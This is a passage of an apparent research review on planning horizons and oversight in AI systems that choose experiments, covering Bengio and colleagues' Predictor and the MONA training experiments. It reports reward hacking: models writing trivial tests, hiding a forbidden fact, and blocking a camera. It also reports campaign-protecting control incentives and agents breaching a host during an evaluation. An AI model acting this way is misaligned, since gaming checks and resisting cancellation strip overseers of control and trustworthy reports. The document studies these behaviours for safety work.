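*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements for the estimator, called the Predictor. The Predictor's training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. The Predictor may forecast an action's effects, but training can't select it for causing them. Any agency that the wider system needs goes into a *scaffold*, separate code that people can audit.

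Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training contains no signal that favours such errors. The theorem doesn't give a value for either, so the guarantee is only as strong as those arguments.

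For experiment selection, the theorem's scope matters more than the size of its bound. The theorem covers only the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave the safety of agentic scaffolds for later work. Code that used the Predictor to plan a ten-round campaign would be part of the scaffold, and it could have a control incentive over whether the campaign continues even if every prediction it used were honest.

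The design's guardrail could help, because the system withholds an output if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. An honest Predictor could estimate whether a proposed step would make people less able to stop the campaign. But people have to list that reduced ability as a harm, because a step that merely keeps a useful study running may not raise the risk of any other listed harm.

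### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues argue that consequence-invariant training doesn't reward a system for making the world easier to predict, even though it rewards accuracy. Observations made after release can enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but they can't affect the run that produced the current Predictor. The argument holds for a predictor with fixed data, but an experiment chooser would need the same restriction. It would lose that restriction if developers trained it on the information that its past campaigns actually produced.

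The 2025 proposal was to ask for predictions in an imaginary world where the system's answer has no effect. Such predictions could be wrong in the real world, where people run an experiment because the system recommended it. To address this, the 2026 version treats releasing a prediction as an intervention whose effects the Predictor can model. That should make the predictions more useful, but it also means the Predictor may represent how its outputs affect a campaign, which is the third condition. Safety then depends more on the training and the scaffold.

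Another objection is that a system can't learn what causes what without intervening in the world. Observational data often fit several causal explanations, and an experiment may be the only way to tell them apart. The proposal's research cycle largely answers this objection, because people can carry out the interventions and return the results. But relying on people may be slow, and laboratories that let their systems run experiments directly could learn faster. So the objection seems stronger as a prediction about competition than as a claim about what a non-agentic system can learn.

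Training might also produce a hidden goal that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system must express its reasoning in statements that people can check, and that a hidden plan would need a rare pattern of coordinated errors. They concede that the network could still hold beliefs it can't express in such statements, so the problem isn't fully solved.

### What an incentive predicts

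An incentive analysis shows which actions would increase a system's objective, but a trained system may act differently, for example because it fails to find one of those actions. In the ten-round example, protection adds 1.24 bits on average, but the total from an unprotected campaign has a standard deviation of about 1.7 bits. A system learning by trial and error would need around eight unprotected campaigns before the average difference reached twice its standard error. A simulator can run eight campaigns in moments, but a laboratory might take years.

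Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour disappears, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A short-sighted system can take the first step of a long plan by accident if that step scores well immediately. Suppose a demonstration for the funding committee yields 0.6 bits and also secures the campaign's funding. One-step selection would choose it over an ordinary 0.5-bit experiment purely for the extra 0.1 bits.

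Behaviour can also come from a different stage of training. Bengio and colleagues warn that language models trained to continue human text may learn to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Choosing experiments by immediate EIG would remove one reason for such a model to protect its campaign, but it wouldn't remove a habit the model had already learned.

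## Training experiments on limiting the planning horizon

An incentive analysis predicts what training should reinforce, and training experiments can test that prediction. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained systems on the same tasks with the same rewards, using either ordinary reinforcement learning or their short-sighted method, MONA. Each task contained an exploit that yielded reward only over several steps. The tasks didn't involve choosing experiments, so applying the results to laboratories requires further argument.

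### How MONA supplies foresight

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Training scores each action by

Score = reward for this step + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a fixed set of rules. It can research the question at length, but it has to judge the action without seeing what the action led to.

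Ordinary reinforcement learning finds by trial and error which early actions lead to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why. With MONA, training reinforces a long plan only if each step earns enough immediate reward or looks useful to the overseer.

In the calibration example, one-step selection never chooses the calibration run, but a scientist who knew the instrument could add credit for it. The credit wouldn't have to be accurate. If the scientist valued the other options correctly but calibration at only 0.2 bits, a fifth of its true value, the system would still calibrate.

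Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea to the "approval-directed agents" that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, also credits Jonathan Uesato's work on *process supervision*, which rewards a system for its individual steps. Lindner adds that people now mostly use the term for training that rewards each step but still optimises the sum of those rewards. The ordinary training in DeepMind's experiments worked this way, so the comparison tests the effect of the shorter horizon rather than of step-by-step rewards.

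### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the first task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved small programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then the program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's score was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This setup imitates situations where people rely on a system to help measure its own performance.

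The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score, so training on their sum favors tests that are correct but trivial. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing such tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

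Across ten runs with each method, ordinary training gave higher scores on the models' own tests, while MONA gave higher scores on separate tests that the models never saw. Both kinds of model tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this artificial setup probably affected what the model tried and learned.

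Filan doubts that the short horizon explains the whole result. A trivial test and a thorough one that are equally correct should earn the same score in the first step, so MONA gives no reason to prefer the thorough one. Lindner replies that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests somewhat higher scores without being instructed to, and that the team never ran a version that scored correctness alone. Both kinds of training used the same scoring model, so the horizon does explain the difference between them. But the scoring model's preference for thorough tests and the trained model's existing habits may have contributed to the good tests that MONA produced.

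The second task was reviewing loan applications, with five runs for each training method. A model given ordinary training learned to pass itself a forbidden fact about applicants in disguised form, while a model trained with MONA did not.

### A camera that the system can block

The third task used longer sequences in a much simpler world. A system moves around a 4 × 4 grid and pushes boxes into a hole, earning 1 point per box and losing 0.01 per move. People want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the system can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. If the system counts reward from the whole episode, blocking the camera always earns more, because the second box adds 1 point and using all 50 allowed moves loses only 0.5.

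Farquhar and colleagues computed the best behaviour for planning horizons from one move to the full 50. They set approval equal to the exact future value of each position for a system that behaves as people want. The system pushed in a single box when its horizon was one move, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was longer.

A further experiment added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The one-move system then did the task less reliably and needed a longer horizon to do it well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good performance without blocking the camera. With no approval at all, the system also needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but it blocked the camera less than it did with very noisy approval, so a bad overseer can be worse than none.

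To test whether MONA succeeded only because the system never came across the exploit, the researchers started training with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives exact figures for the neural-network version and tries replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one. The learned overseer has two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other the exploit, and its approval is the difference between their estimates.

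| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original code, so they confirm the published result but don't independently replicate it. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to exploit anything. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might bring back the intended behaviour or the exploit. Heath also ran most settings only once.

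### Approval that depends on outcomes

Basing an overseer's forecasts on actual outcomes would make them more accurate, but it can also make the method fail. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision after each summary, and used the result as approval for the summary. The system no longer had any reason to set up its own later steps, but it soon learned to influence the frozen model's decisions by conveying the forbidden fact through the tone of its summaries.

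Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the exact value of continuing with the best possible policy, one-step training produces the best policy for the whole task. This is the same recursion as in campaign-level planning, with approval as the continuation value. If approval instead equals the value of continuing as a human expert would, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore be very capable, but its safety depends on where the approval comes from, because later payoffs can still influence one-step training through the approval.

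The researchers rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive, so the researchers usually prefer to have the overseer predict how useful the action will be if the system carries on. A prediction market is riskier, because traders may foresee a high reward without anyone checking how it would come about. The least safe is to wait for the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

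Filan identifies the dangerous case as an overseer who foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but not that the reward will come from cheating. An overseer who didn't foresee the reward wouldn't credit the step, and one who foresaw the cheating would refuse to. Lindner thinks such partial foresight is unlikely when a person reasons through the consequences, but he accepts that a prediction market could produce it.

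In a laboratory, approval would depend on outcomes in this way if it were based on how much information past campaigns produced. Heath raises a related problem for automated science. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results encourages selective data collection, while one who only checks that the system followed a registered plan may prevent it from discovering anything.

### What the method gives up

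MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the coding task, some models still wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each of their own tests, though the length penalty discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, which seems reasonable for short steps but less so for longer ones.

The method also loses good plans that overseers can't appreciate in advance. The researchers cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move. Filan is less sure, because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests measuring this loss by training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as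 the approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought exploits would do limited harm at that stage and advised better monitoring first, except where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. Lindner says the biggest gap in the work is the lack of a realistic demonstration. The team said in the discussion of its own summary of the paper that its core members had moved on to other projects.

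### Three places to put a cap

MONA limits the horizon of the training objective. Designers of a system that chooses experiments could also limit how many steps it simulates before each choice, or how many experiments a campaign can include.

| Cap on | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The later rewards that training credits to an action | Search before each choice, and plans the model already knows |
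| Look-ahead at run time | The steps a planner simulates before choosing | Later payoffs built into a trained policy or value estimate |
| Campaign length | The experiments that people allow | Planning within the campaign, and effects on the next one |

A cap on the planning horizon at run time can't replace a cap during training, or vice versa. Foster and colleagues' network was trained to account for all 30 measurements, but a run-time cap wouldn't affect it because it simulates nothing when it picks a sensor position. Conversely, a model trained with a one-step objective can still be used in a roll-out that simulates an entire campaign.

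The cap on the planning horizon during training can be set between the horizons of MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. With a cap of M steps, training counts the rewards from the next M steps and adds approval to account for later ones. Longer horizons usually increase both capability and risk, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which a system with a one-step horizon ends with 91 points and one with a two-step horizon ends with −91.

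### How a cap leaks

A cap on the planning horizon limits the number of steps, so its effect depends on how a step is defined. Suppose a robotic laboratory offers each ten-round plan from the cancellation example as a single experiment. A one-step rule would then count the information from all ten rounds and pick the plan that spends its first round removing the risk of cancellation, because it yields 4.5 bits rather than 3.26. Filan describes a harder case, in which the single step launches another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer can check the optimiser's purpose but can't foresee how it will pursue it.

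Lindner advises choosing the longest step that is still too short for the system to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For a research agent, that might mean judging an hour's work at a time instead of a day's.

A learned value estimate can also introduce long-horizon planning into a system that looks only one step ahead. In the same example, a value network trained on complete campaigns could credit the protective step with the 4.5 bits that follow it. A one-step system using that network would take the protective step at once, because the step's estimated value already includes the later gains.

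A capable model may also plan even if its training objective doesn't reward planning. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs because they imitate people who plan. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system might reason about its own situation and choose one action that commits its later selves to a goal. MONA wouldn't reward this, but it might not prevent it. Their experiments don't show how likely it is.

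Campaign length is the easiest limit on the planning horizon to enforce, though it may also be the easiest to misjudge. With five rounds and a 10% risk, protecting the campaign is not quite worthwhile. If people usually renew a successful campaign for another five rounds, and developers train the system on the combined results, the effective horizon is ten rounds and protection is well worthwhile.

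### Caps on the two worked examples

The calibration and cancellation examples seem to leave plenty of room for a safe cap on the planning horizon. Looking two steps ahead is enough to calibrate and then read the bit, which gains the full 1 bit instead of 0.057. Preventing cancellation is worthwhile only with a horizon of at least six steps at a 10% risk, or at least three at a 50% risk. With two steps it is never worthwhile, whatever the risk, because protection yields 0.5 bits in total and carrying on yields 0.5 bits before the risk arises.

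A cap of five steps would also work at a 10% risk of cancellation, but only by a small margin. If the true risk were 12%, carrying on would yield 1.97 bits over five rounds and protection would yield 2.00, so protection would be the better choice. A designer who relied on that cap would need to know the risk quite precisely.

The range of safe caps also depends on every round yielding the same amount of information. Suppose today's experiment would yield 0.05 bits and tomorrow's 1 bit, with a 10% risk of cancellation in between. Running both experiments yields an expected 0.95 bits, while spending today on removing the risk yields 1 bit, so even a two-step planner would choose protection over today's experiment. Over two steps, protection yields more whenever the risk multiplied by tomorrow's yield exceeds today's yield.

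Useful preparation creates this pattern because it puts the information at the end. Suppose the laboratory that must prepare a reference sample before it can calibrate has four rounds, with a 10% chance of cancellation after each. A system that looks two steps ahead never prepares the sample, since no two-step plan that starts that way yields any information. A system that looks three steps ahead prepares it in the first round. In the second round, the useful work needs only two of the three steps in its plan. The system uses the spare step to protect the campaign, because protecting it, calibrating and then reading the bit yields 1 bit, compared with 0.9 for calibrating straight away. In this laboratory, the shortest cap that allows the useful plan also allows the protective step.

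Farquhar and colleagues found a similar dependence in the grid. They varied the number of boxes needed to block the camera from one to three. When the exploit needed more boxes, the system could be trained with a longer horizon without learning it. They note that in practice designers won't know how complicated the exploit is and will have to guess cautiously. In a laboratory, a horizon kept short to prevent the exploit may also be too short for the preparation.

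A scientist's approval could separate useful preparation from steps that prevent a review, even though a cap on the planning horizon can't. The system would look only one step ahead, and the scientist would add credit for preparing the sample and calibrating, but none for preventing a review. The scientist would still have to recognise such steps, and a flattering report to the funder may look like good practice.

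## Tests of language-model systems that choose their own experiments

Designers have to know what sets a system's planning horizon before they can cap it. In a DAD network, the training objective sets the horizon, but a language model that chooses experiments usually has no such objective. How far ahead it plans depends on its general training, its prompt and, in many systems, a program that searches among its proposals. Often nobody has chosen a specific horizon.

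In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), an agent explores its environment for a fixed number of steps before it is given a task, then uses what it learned to carry out the task. Because the procedure requires this exploration, the agent doesn't need to recognize its later value.

Adding search doesn't necessarily make an agent better at planning ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) points out that beam search, which keeps several partial plans instead of one, still ranks them by the same step-by-step score that a greedy agent uses. In the calibration example, a beam search that keeps two options and ranks them by immediate EIG would keep the crude test and a guessed setting, and drop the calibration run.

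Language models can also be short-sighted on long tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents chose which of two peers to delegate to in each of 50 rounds. They typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often even when it was the worse one. This resembles a greedy bandit rule, which can stay on an inferior arm indefinitely.

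### Searching for surprising results

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data and analyses the output. The system then scores the hypothesis by how much the result changed the model's belief in it.

To measure that change, the program asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, then shows it the result and asks 30 more times. Suppose the model answers yes 24 times before seeing the result and 3 times after. With a uniform prior, the first 30 answers give a Beta(25, 7) distribution, whose mean is 0.78. Adding the second 30 gives Beta(28, 34), whose mean is 0.45. *Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far the second has moved from the first and is about 7.6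 nats in this example.

The search itself uses a cruder score. A hypothesis scores 1 if the mean crosses 0.5, as it does in this example, and 0 otherwise. With 9 yes answers after the test instead of 3, the mean would fall only to 0.55 and the hypothesis would score 0.

Bayesian surprise equals EIG when averaged over the outcomes that a model predicts. AutoDiscovery instead scores each result after running the test, so it has no forecast of what testing a new hypothesis will reveal. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search* to decide which hypothesis to follow up next. Each hypothesis is a node in a tree, and the model proposes follow-up hypotheses after reading the results on the branch above. A node's score is the share of surprising results among the node and its descendants, plus a bonus that shrinks as the search visits that branch more often.

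Suppose one branch has yielded 16 surprises in 40 tests and another 3 in 10. A greedy search continues with the first, because its rate of surprises is higher (0.40 versus 0.30). With the bonus strength set to 1, the scores become 0.84 and 1.18, so the tree search tries the second.

Agarwal and colleagues gave each search method 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, using GPT-4o throughout.

| Method | How it chooses what to build on |
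|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Each hypothesis starts afresh, with no earlier results |
| Linear search | Continues a single chain, with up to 100 earlier hypotheses in view |
| Greedy tree search | Follows the branch with the highest share of surprises |
| Beam search | Generates 64 candidates at each level and keeps the best 8 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Follows the share of surprises plus the bonus |

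Monte Carlo tree search found 5% to 29% more surprising results than the other methods and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. Its rate of discovery fell very little over the 500 hypotheses, while the other methods slowed down. All the tree searches beat repeated sampling and linear search.

This is good evidence that building on earlier results helps, but weaker evidence about planning. Both the greedy version and the full method credit a hypothesis with the surprises of its descendants, so their horizon is the same and the gap between them measures the value of the bonus. That gap disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length. They suggest that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, so the bonus has less to correct. The tests also only analyse existing data, with no sample to preserve or instrument to prepare, so running one doesn't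 affect what the system can do next.

A result that is surprising to the model may already be known to people. Annotators with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject were surprised by 67% of the results that were surprising to the model. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was between 11% and 21%.

A revision from February 2026 reports a result that favours computing beliefs outside the model. GPT-4o gave the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan a probability of 0.96. After reading 25 facts in favour and 25 against, it gave 0.51, as if its prior had been 0.5. Combining the same answers by Bayes' rule gave 0.74. The test covered only one hypothesis, but a system that drops its earlier beliefs can't accumulate information over a series of experiments.

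### Information about how to investigate

In *Learning to Explore Through Information-Directed Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, a 2026 final report for a Stanford course, Zheng tries to separate gaining information from learning how to gain it. Because this is one student's course project, its results need more caution than those of an established research group. Zheng prompts the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash to keep two written beliefs, one about the answer to the task and one about which ways of investigating work. A myopic version keeps only the belief about the answer and picks the action with the highest estimated EIG about the answer.

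The fuller version adapts information-directed sampling. It squares the amount of information about the answer that an action sacrifices, then divides by the amount the action would reveal about the best way to investigate. Zheng first tests the rule on a bandit problem small enough to calculate exactly, in which the solution lies in one of two groups and on one of two sides.

| Action | Total EIG | EIG about the group | Information given up | Ratio |
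|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.108 bits | 0.108 bits | 0.099 bits | 0.091 |
| Probe | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits | 0.207 bits | 0.043 |

The myopic rule always takes the specialist action, while the ratio favours the probe, which identifies the group and therefore the specialist to use later. In larger versions of the problem, the myopic rule's regret was 4.5 to 7.4 times that of the ratio-based rule.

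However, the report's formula doesn't match this table. Zheng defines the information given up as how much less informative an action is than the most informative one available. The specialist gives up nothing by that definition, so its ratio is zero and the rule makes the same choice as the myopic one. The table's figures seem to compare each action with the best choice for someone who already knew the group. In the later tasks the language model estimates these quantities itself, so it is unclear which definition it used.

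| Task | No investigation | Ordinary reasoning agent | Myopic EIG | EIG plus strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up GPU programs | 0.97× | 1.22× | 1.30× | 1.52× |
| Programming in obscure languages, share of tests passed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Predicting which cases the US Supreme Court will hear, F1 score | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The advantage over myopic EIG was statistically significant on the first two tasks but not on the third (p = 0.161). The advantage was largest, at 23.3 percentage points, for the programming language Shakespeare. Zheng attributes such gains to languages that rarely appear in training data, but the second-largest gain, 9.2 points, came in Befunge-98, which the report lists among the less scarce languages.

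The fuller agent also had a different prompt and an extra set of notes, so the ratio may not be what helped. Testing an agent that kept notes on strategy but still chose by myopic EIG would separate the effect of the notes from that of the ratio. The fuller agent scores one action at a time, without simulating later experiments, and gives credit for information that should be useful later, much as a scientist might for a calibration run. The project is therefore stronger evidence for telling a model to value such information than for campaign-level planning.

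### Finding invented laws

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, tested whether a language-model system could discover rules it couldn't have read about. For *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five virtual worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had three to six instruments and about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth.

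The Albert system divides the work among copies of a model. One makes the first observations, and then a "theorist" proposes hypotheses with experiments to test them, a "director" picks an experiment, and a "technician" runs it. The cycle repeats until the director judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed. The procedure doesn't compute EIG or fix the number of experiments, so the length of the campaign depends mostly on the director's judgement.

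According to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every relationship in the causal world and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any other world.

These figures come from the best of three runs. A model equally likely to find one, two or three rules on each run would average 2 per run, but its best of three would average 2.67. Rowstron and Chadha didn't subtract points for false rules, so a system that guessed freely could score as well as a careful one. The results show that these models can find some unfamiliar rules by experiment, but the test had no one-step version of Albert for comparison.

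A second test shows that the length of a campaign can vary widely with the model. The models searched for a good alloy by adjusting 40 quantities and were penalised for each experiment after the first 15. When they could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini found better materials on average, but it often wrote large optimisation programs that ran out of time.

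### Comparisons with one-step selection and lookahead

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) compares language models directly with one-step selection. Ten models each had five experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms a simulated chemical reaction followed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more accurate than both a fixed spread of conditions and Bayesian optimisation, a standard adaptive method. A program that chose each experiment by approximate one-step EIG was more accurate still.

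The program had an advantage in this comparison because it could simulate every mechanism before choosing, while the models couldn't. Still, the result suggests that these models could have benefited from better one-step choices, even without a longer planning horizon. Kuroki and colleagues didn't test a planner that considered all five experiments together. They also had the models' written reasoning scored, mostly by language models. The weaker models were often good at updating their beliefs and telling mechanisms apart, but less reliable at using this to design experiments and make sharp predictions. Chemists' ratings supported the scores for predictions, and less consistently for experiment design.

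*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) varies the planning horizon. In a version of Twenty Questions, language models supply the answers and a separate program chooses the questions. Looking three questions ahead instead of two raised the share of items identified by 3.7 percentage points when Qwen models answered and by 4.5 points when GLM models answered. On nine ordinary datasets, the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

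The accuracy of the program's model of the answers mattered far more. In the first round of tests, the three-step planner identified 48% to 50% of items when the answers used for planning came from the same family as those in the game, and 18% or 19% when they came from the other family. Planning for answers from either family recovered most of the loss.

Sengupta also finds that a one-step score can replace most of the lookahead if it measures information about a well-chosen hidden cause instead of the final answer. On one set of constructed problems, such a score, combined with a stopping rule and a simple roll-out, nearly matched three-step lookahead with about a twelfth of the search.

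The system's performance depends heavily on which variables the cause includes, as it did when the laboratory counted instrument settings as something to learn. Suppose a system can ask two questions to find out whether two hidden bits match. If the cause consists of only those bits, asking about either one gives 1 bit of information, and the system asks about both. Suppose the cause also includes an irrelevant fact with four equally likely values. Asking about that fact gives 2 bits, so the system asks about it first and has only one question left for the two hidden bits. Sengupta proves that the system's payoff then falls to zero, even with the roll-out, while exact two-step lookahead is unaffected.

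### Conduct over long tasks

None of these tests measured whether a system tried to protect or extend its campaign. Evidence about unwanted behavior comes mainly from incidents in other kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its evaluations had missed. It then added evaluations, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. OpenAI explains that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

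A model that considered only its next step would still cause more incidents in longer tasks, because each step adds another chance of an unwanted action. If that chance is 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one unwanted action is 1% in a task of ten steps and 63% in a task of 1,000. OpenAI's account describes what happened in use and doesn't compare the model with a matched one trained on a shorter horizon.

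In the other case, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work of three researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

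Learning about a scorer can be a step towards a higher score later, which fits an explanation based on planning. But a one-step system also has a reason to interfere with its scoring if a single action is enough, and general training may have taught the agents to look for weaknesses. The agents could also exchange messages, which makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to any one agent's planning horizon. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so the record of the agents' reasoning is also imperfect. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

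A milder case occurred in early runs of ARIA's test, when some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of running new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha closed off access to the logs to keep the runs independent, though they don't consider the agents' behavior cheating, because old logs are useful evidence. Reading a log that contains the answer has a very high immediate EIG, so one-step selection would also choose it.

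To isolate the horizon, developers would have to repeat the comparison between MONA and ordinary training on long tasks like these.

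## How to audit an experiment justified by later payoff

When a system picks an experiment for its immediate information, the next result gives some evidence about whether the choice was sound. A calibration run that reveals nothing about the hidden bit is harder to check because its justification is the continuation value, which depends on an experiment the laboratory hasn't run yet and on the system's later choices. If the system changes its plan after calibrating, no result will test the original prediction.

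An auditor could check the choice of experiment by writing down the predicted later payoff beforehand and comparing it with what happens. The procedure as a whole is a proposal, though researchers have tried some of its steps separately.

| Step | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Split the score into immediate EIG and continuation value | A theorem |
| Compute the information forgone now | Arithmetic, if the EIGs are accurate |
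| Record which later experiments should repay it, and when | Step-by-step forecasts in a simulated taxi task |
| Block the payoff and see whether the choice changes | Tests in mazes and a traffic simulator |
| Re-estimate the payoff under another model | Simulations with a changed prior |
| Compare promised with realised information | None, only a proposal |
| Recalculate with the chance of an early end held fixed | None, only a proposal |

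### What the choice gives up now

To separate an experiment's immediate EIG from its continuation value, the auditor can use Hedman and colleagues' method to split the total EIG at the point just after that experiment.

The *immediate information forgone* is the highest EIG available now minus the EIG of the chosen experiment. The crude test is the best one-step choice, with an EIG of 0.029 bits, and the calibration run has an EIG of 0, so choosing the calibration run forgoes 0.029 bits. Computing this requires no predictions beyond the next experiment.

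A choice can forgo no immediate information and still depend entirely on later experiments for its payoff. In the test environments of *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, every first action has an EIG of zero, so no choice forgoes any immediate information. The auditor therefore also needs the total information gain predicted for the whole plan. Calibrating is predicted to yield 1 bit over two experiments, compared with 0.057 bits for two crude tests, an advantage of 0.943 bits.

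### Which experiment should repay it

Before the calibration run, the system records that a reading at the right setting in the next experiment will yield 1 bit. Clinical trials use pre-specified plans similarly.

A longer plan needs a forecast for each step. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) train a separate predictor to estimate how likely each event is at each future step, given the first action. In a test on a simulated taxi with 10 units of fuel, it forecast a pickup around step 4 or 5 and a drop-off around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it forecast that the taxi would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger from about step 18.

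The forecasts' root-mean-square error against exact calculations was under 2.5 percentage points for every type of event. The worst errors reached about 28 points for actions the taxi's policy chose and 78 points for actions it rejected. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable, which is fair on average. But an auditor also needs good forecasts for the rejected actions to know what a choice gave up. The researchers didn't test whether the forecasts help people judge a policy.

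The recorded reason may also be wrong. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) tests whether a system takes one action for the sake of a later one by making the later action unavailable and letting the system plan again. The *strategic link score* is how much the probability of the earlier action falls. If the instrument will be unavailable after calibration, the planner runs the crude test instead, so the probability of calibrating falls from 1 to 0 and the score is 1. If the system still calibrated, its recorded reason would be wrong or incomplete.

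Watching the system's ordinary behaviour can't replace this test. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez describe two planners that take the same two actions, but only one takes the first in order to make the second possible.

The test doesn't require access to a system's inner workings. In a traffic simulator, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez closed a road after its tenth junction. The best response was to leave the road at the first junction, but the largest change before the closure was at the ninth, where the share of drivers staying on fell by 25 percentage points. This suggests that the simulated drivers planned only a short way ahead. An auditor could try the same test on a language model by telling it that the instrument will be unavailable after calibration.

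The score can miss a link when an action prepares for several alternatives. If the laboratory had two instruments that shared a setting, calibration would still be worthwhile with only one blocked, so the auditor would have to block both to detect the link.

### Re-estimating the payoff

The auditor next simulates the rest of the campaign, using the system's policy to make the later choices and an independent model to generate the outcomes. Suppose this model includes a 20% chance that the instrument drifts to a random setting before the reading. Under this model, the reading is right 91% of the time and worth 0.57 bits instead of 1. The system overestimated the reading's value, but its choice was still sound because two crude tests yield only 0.057 bits. Calibrating remains the better choice unless the chance of drift exceeds about 82%.

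Hedman and colleagues ran a simpler version of this check, in which they tested a policy under a changed prior but kept the same measurement model.

Because the EIG relies on the model twice, a wrong model tends to inflate the predicted information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on two problems, with 10,000 simulated experiments each. One was fitting a line to data with more extreme errors than the model assumed, and the other was comparing two groups' response rates when the responses varied more than the model assumed. In both, the usual posterior was overconfident, with the true values falling within its stated ranges much less often than they should have. The usual measure also reported larger information gains than a more cautious one, but it calculated them with the wrong model.

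Their more cautious score assumes the worst data-generating process within a set distance of the model. This amounts to raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before updating beliefs. With α = 1/2, a positive result on the 90% accurate disease test multiplies the odds of disease by 3 instead of 9, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.9. The test's score falls from 0.531 to 0.322 bits.

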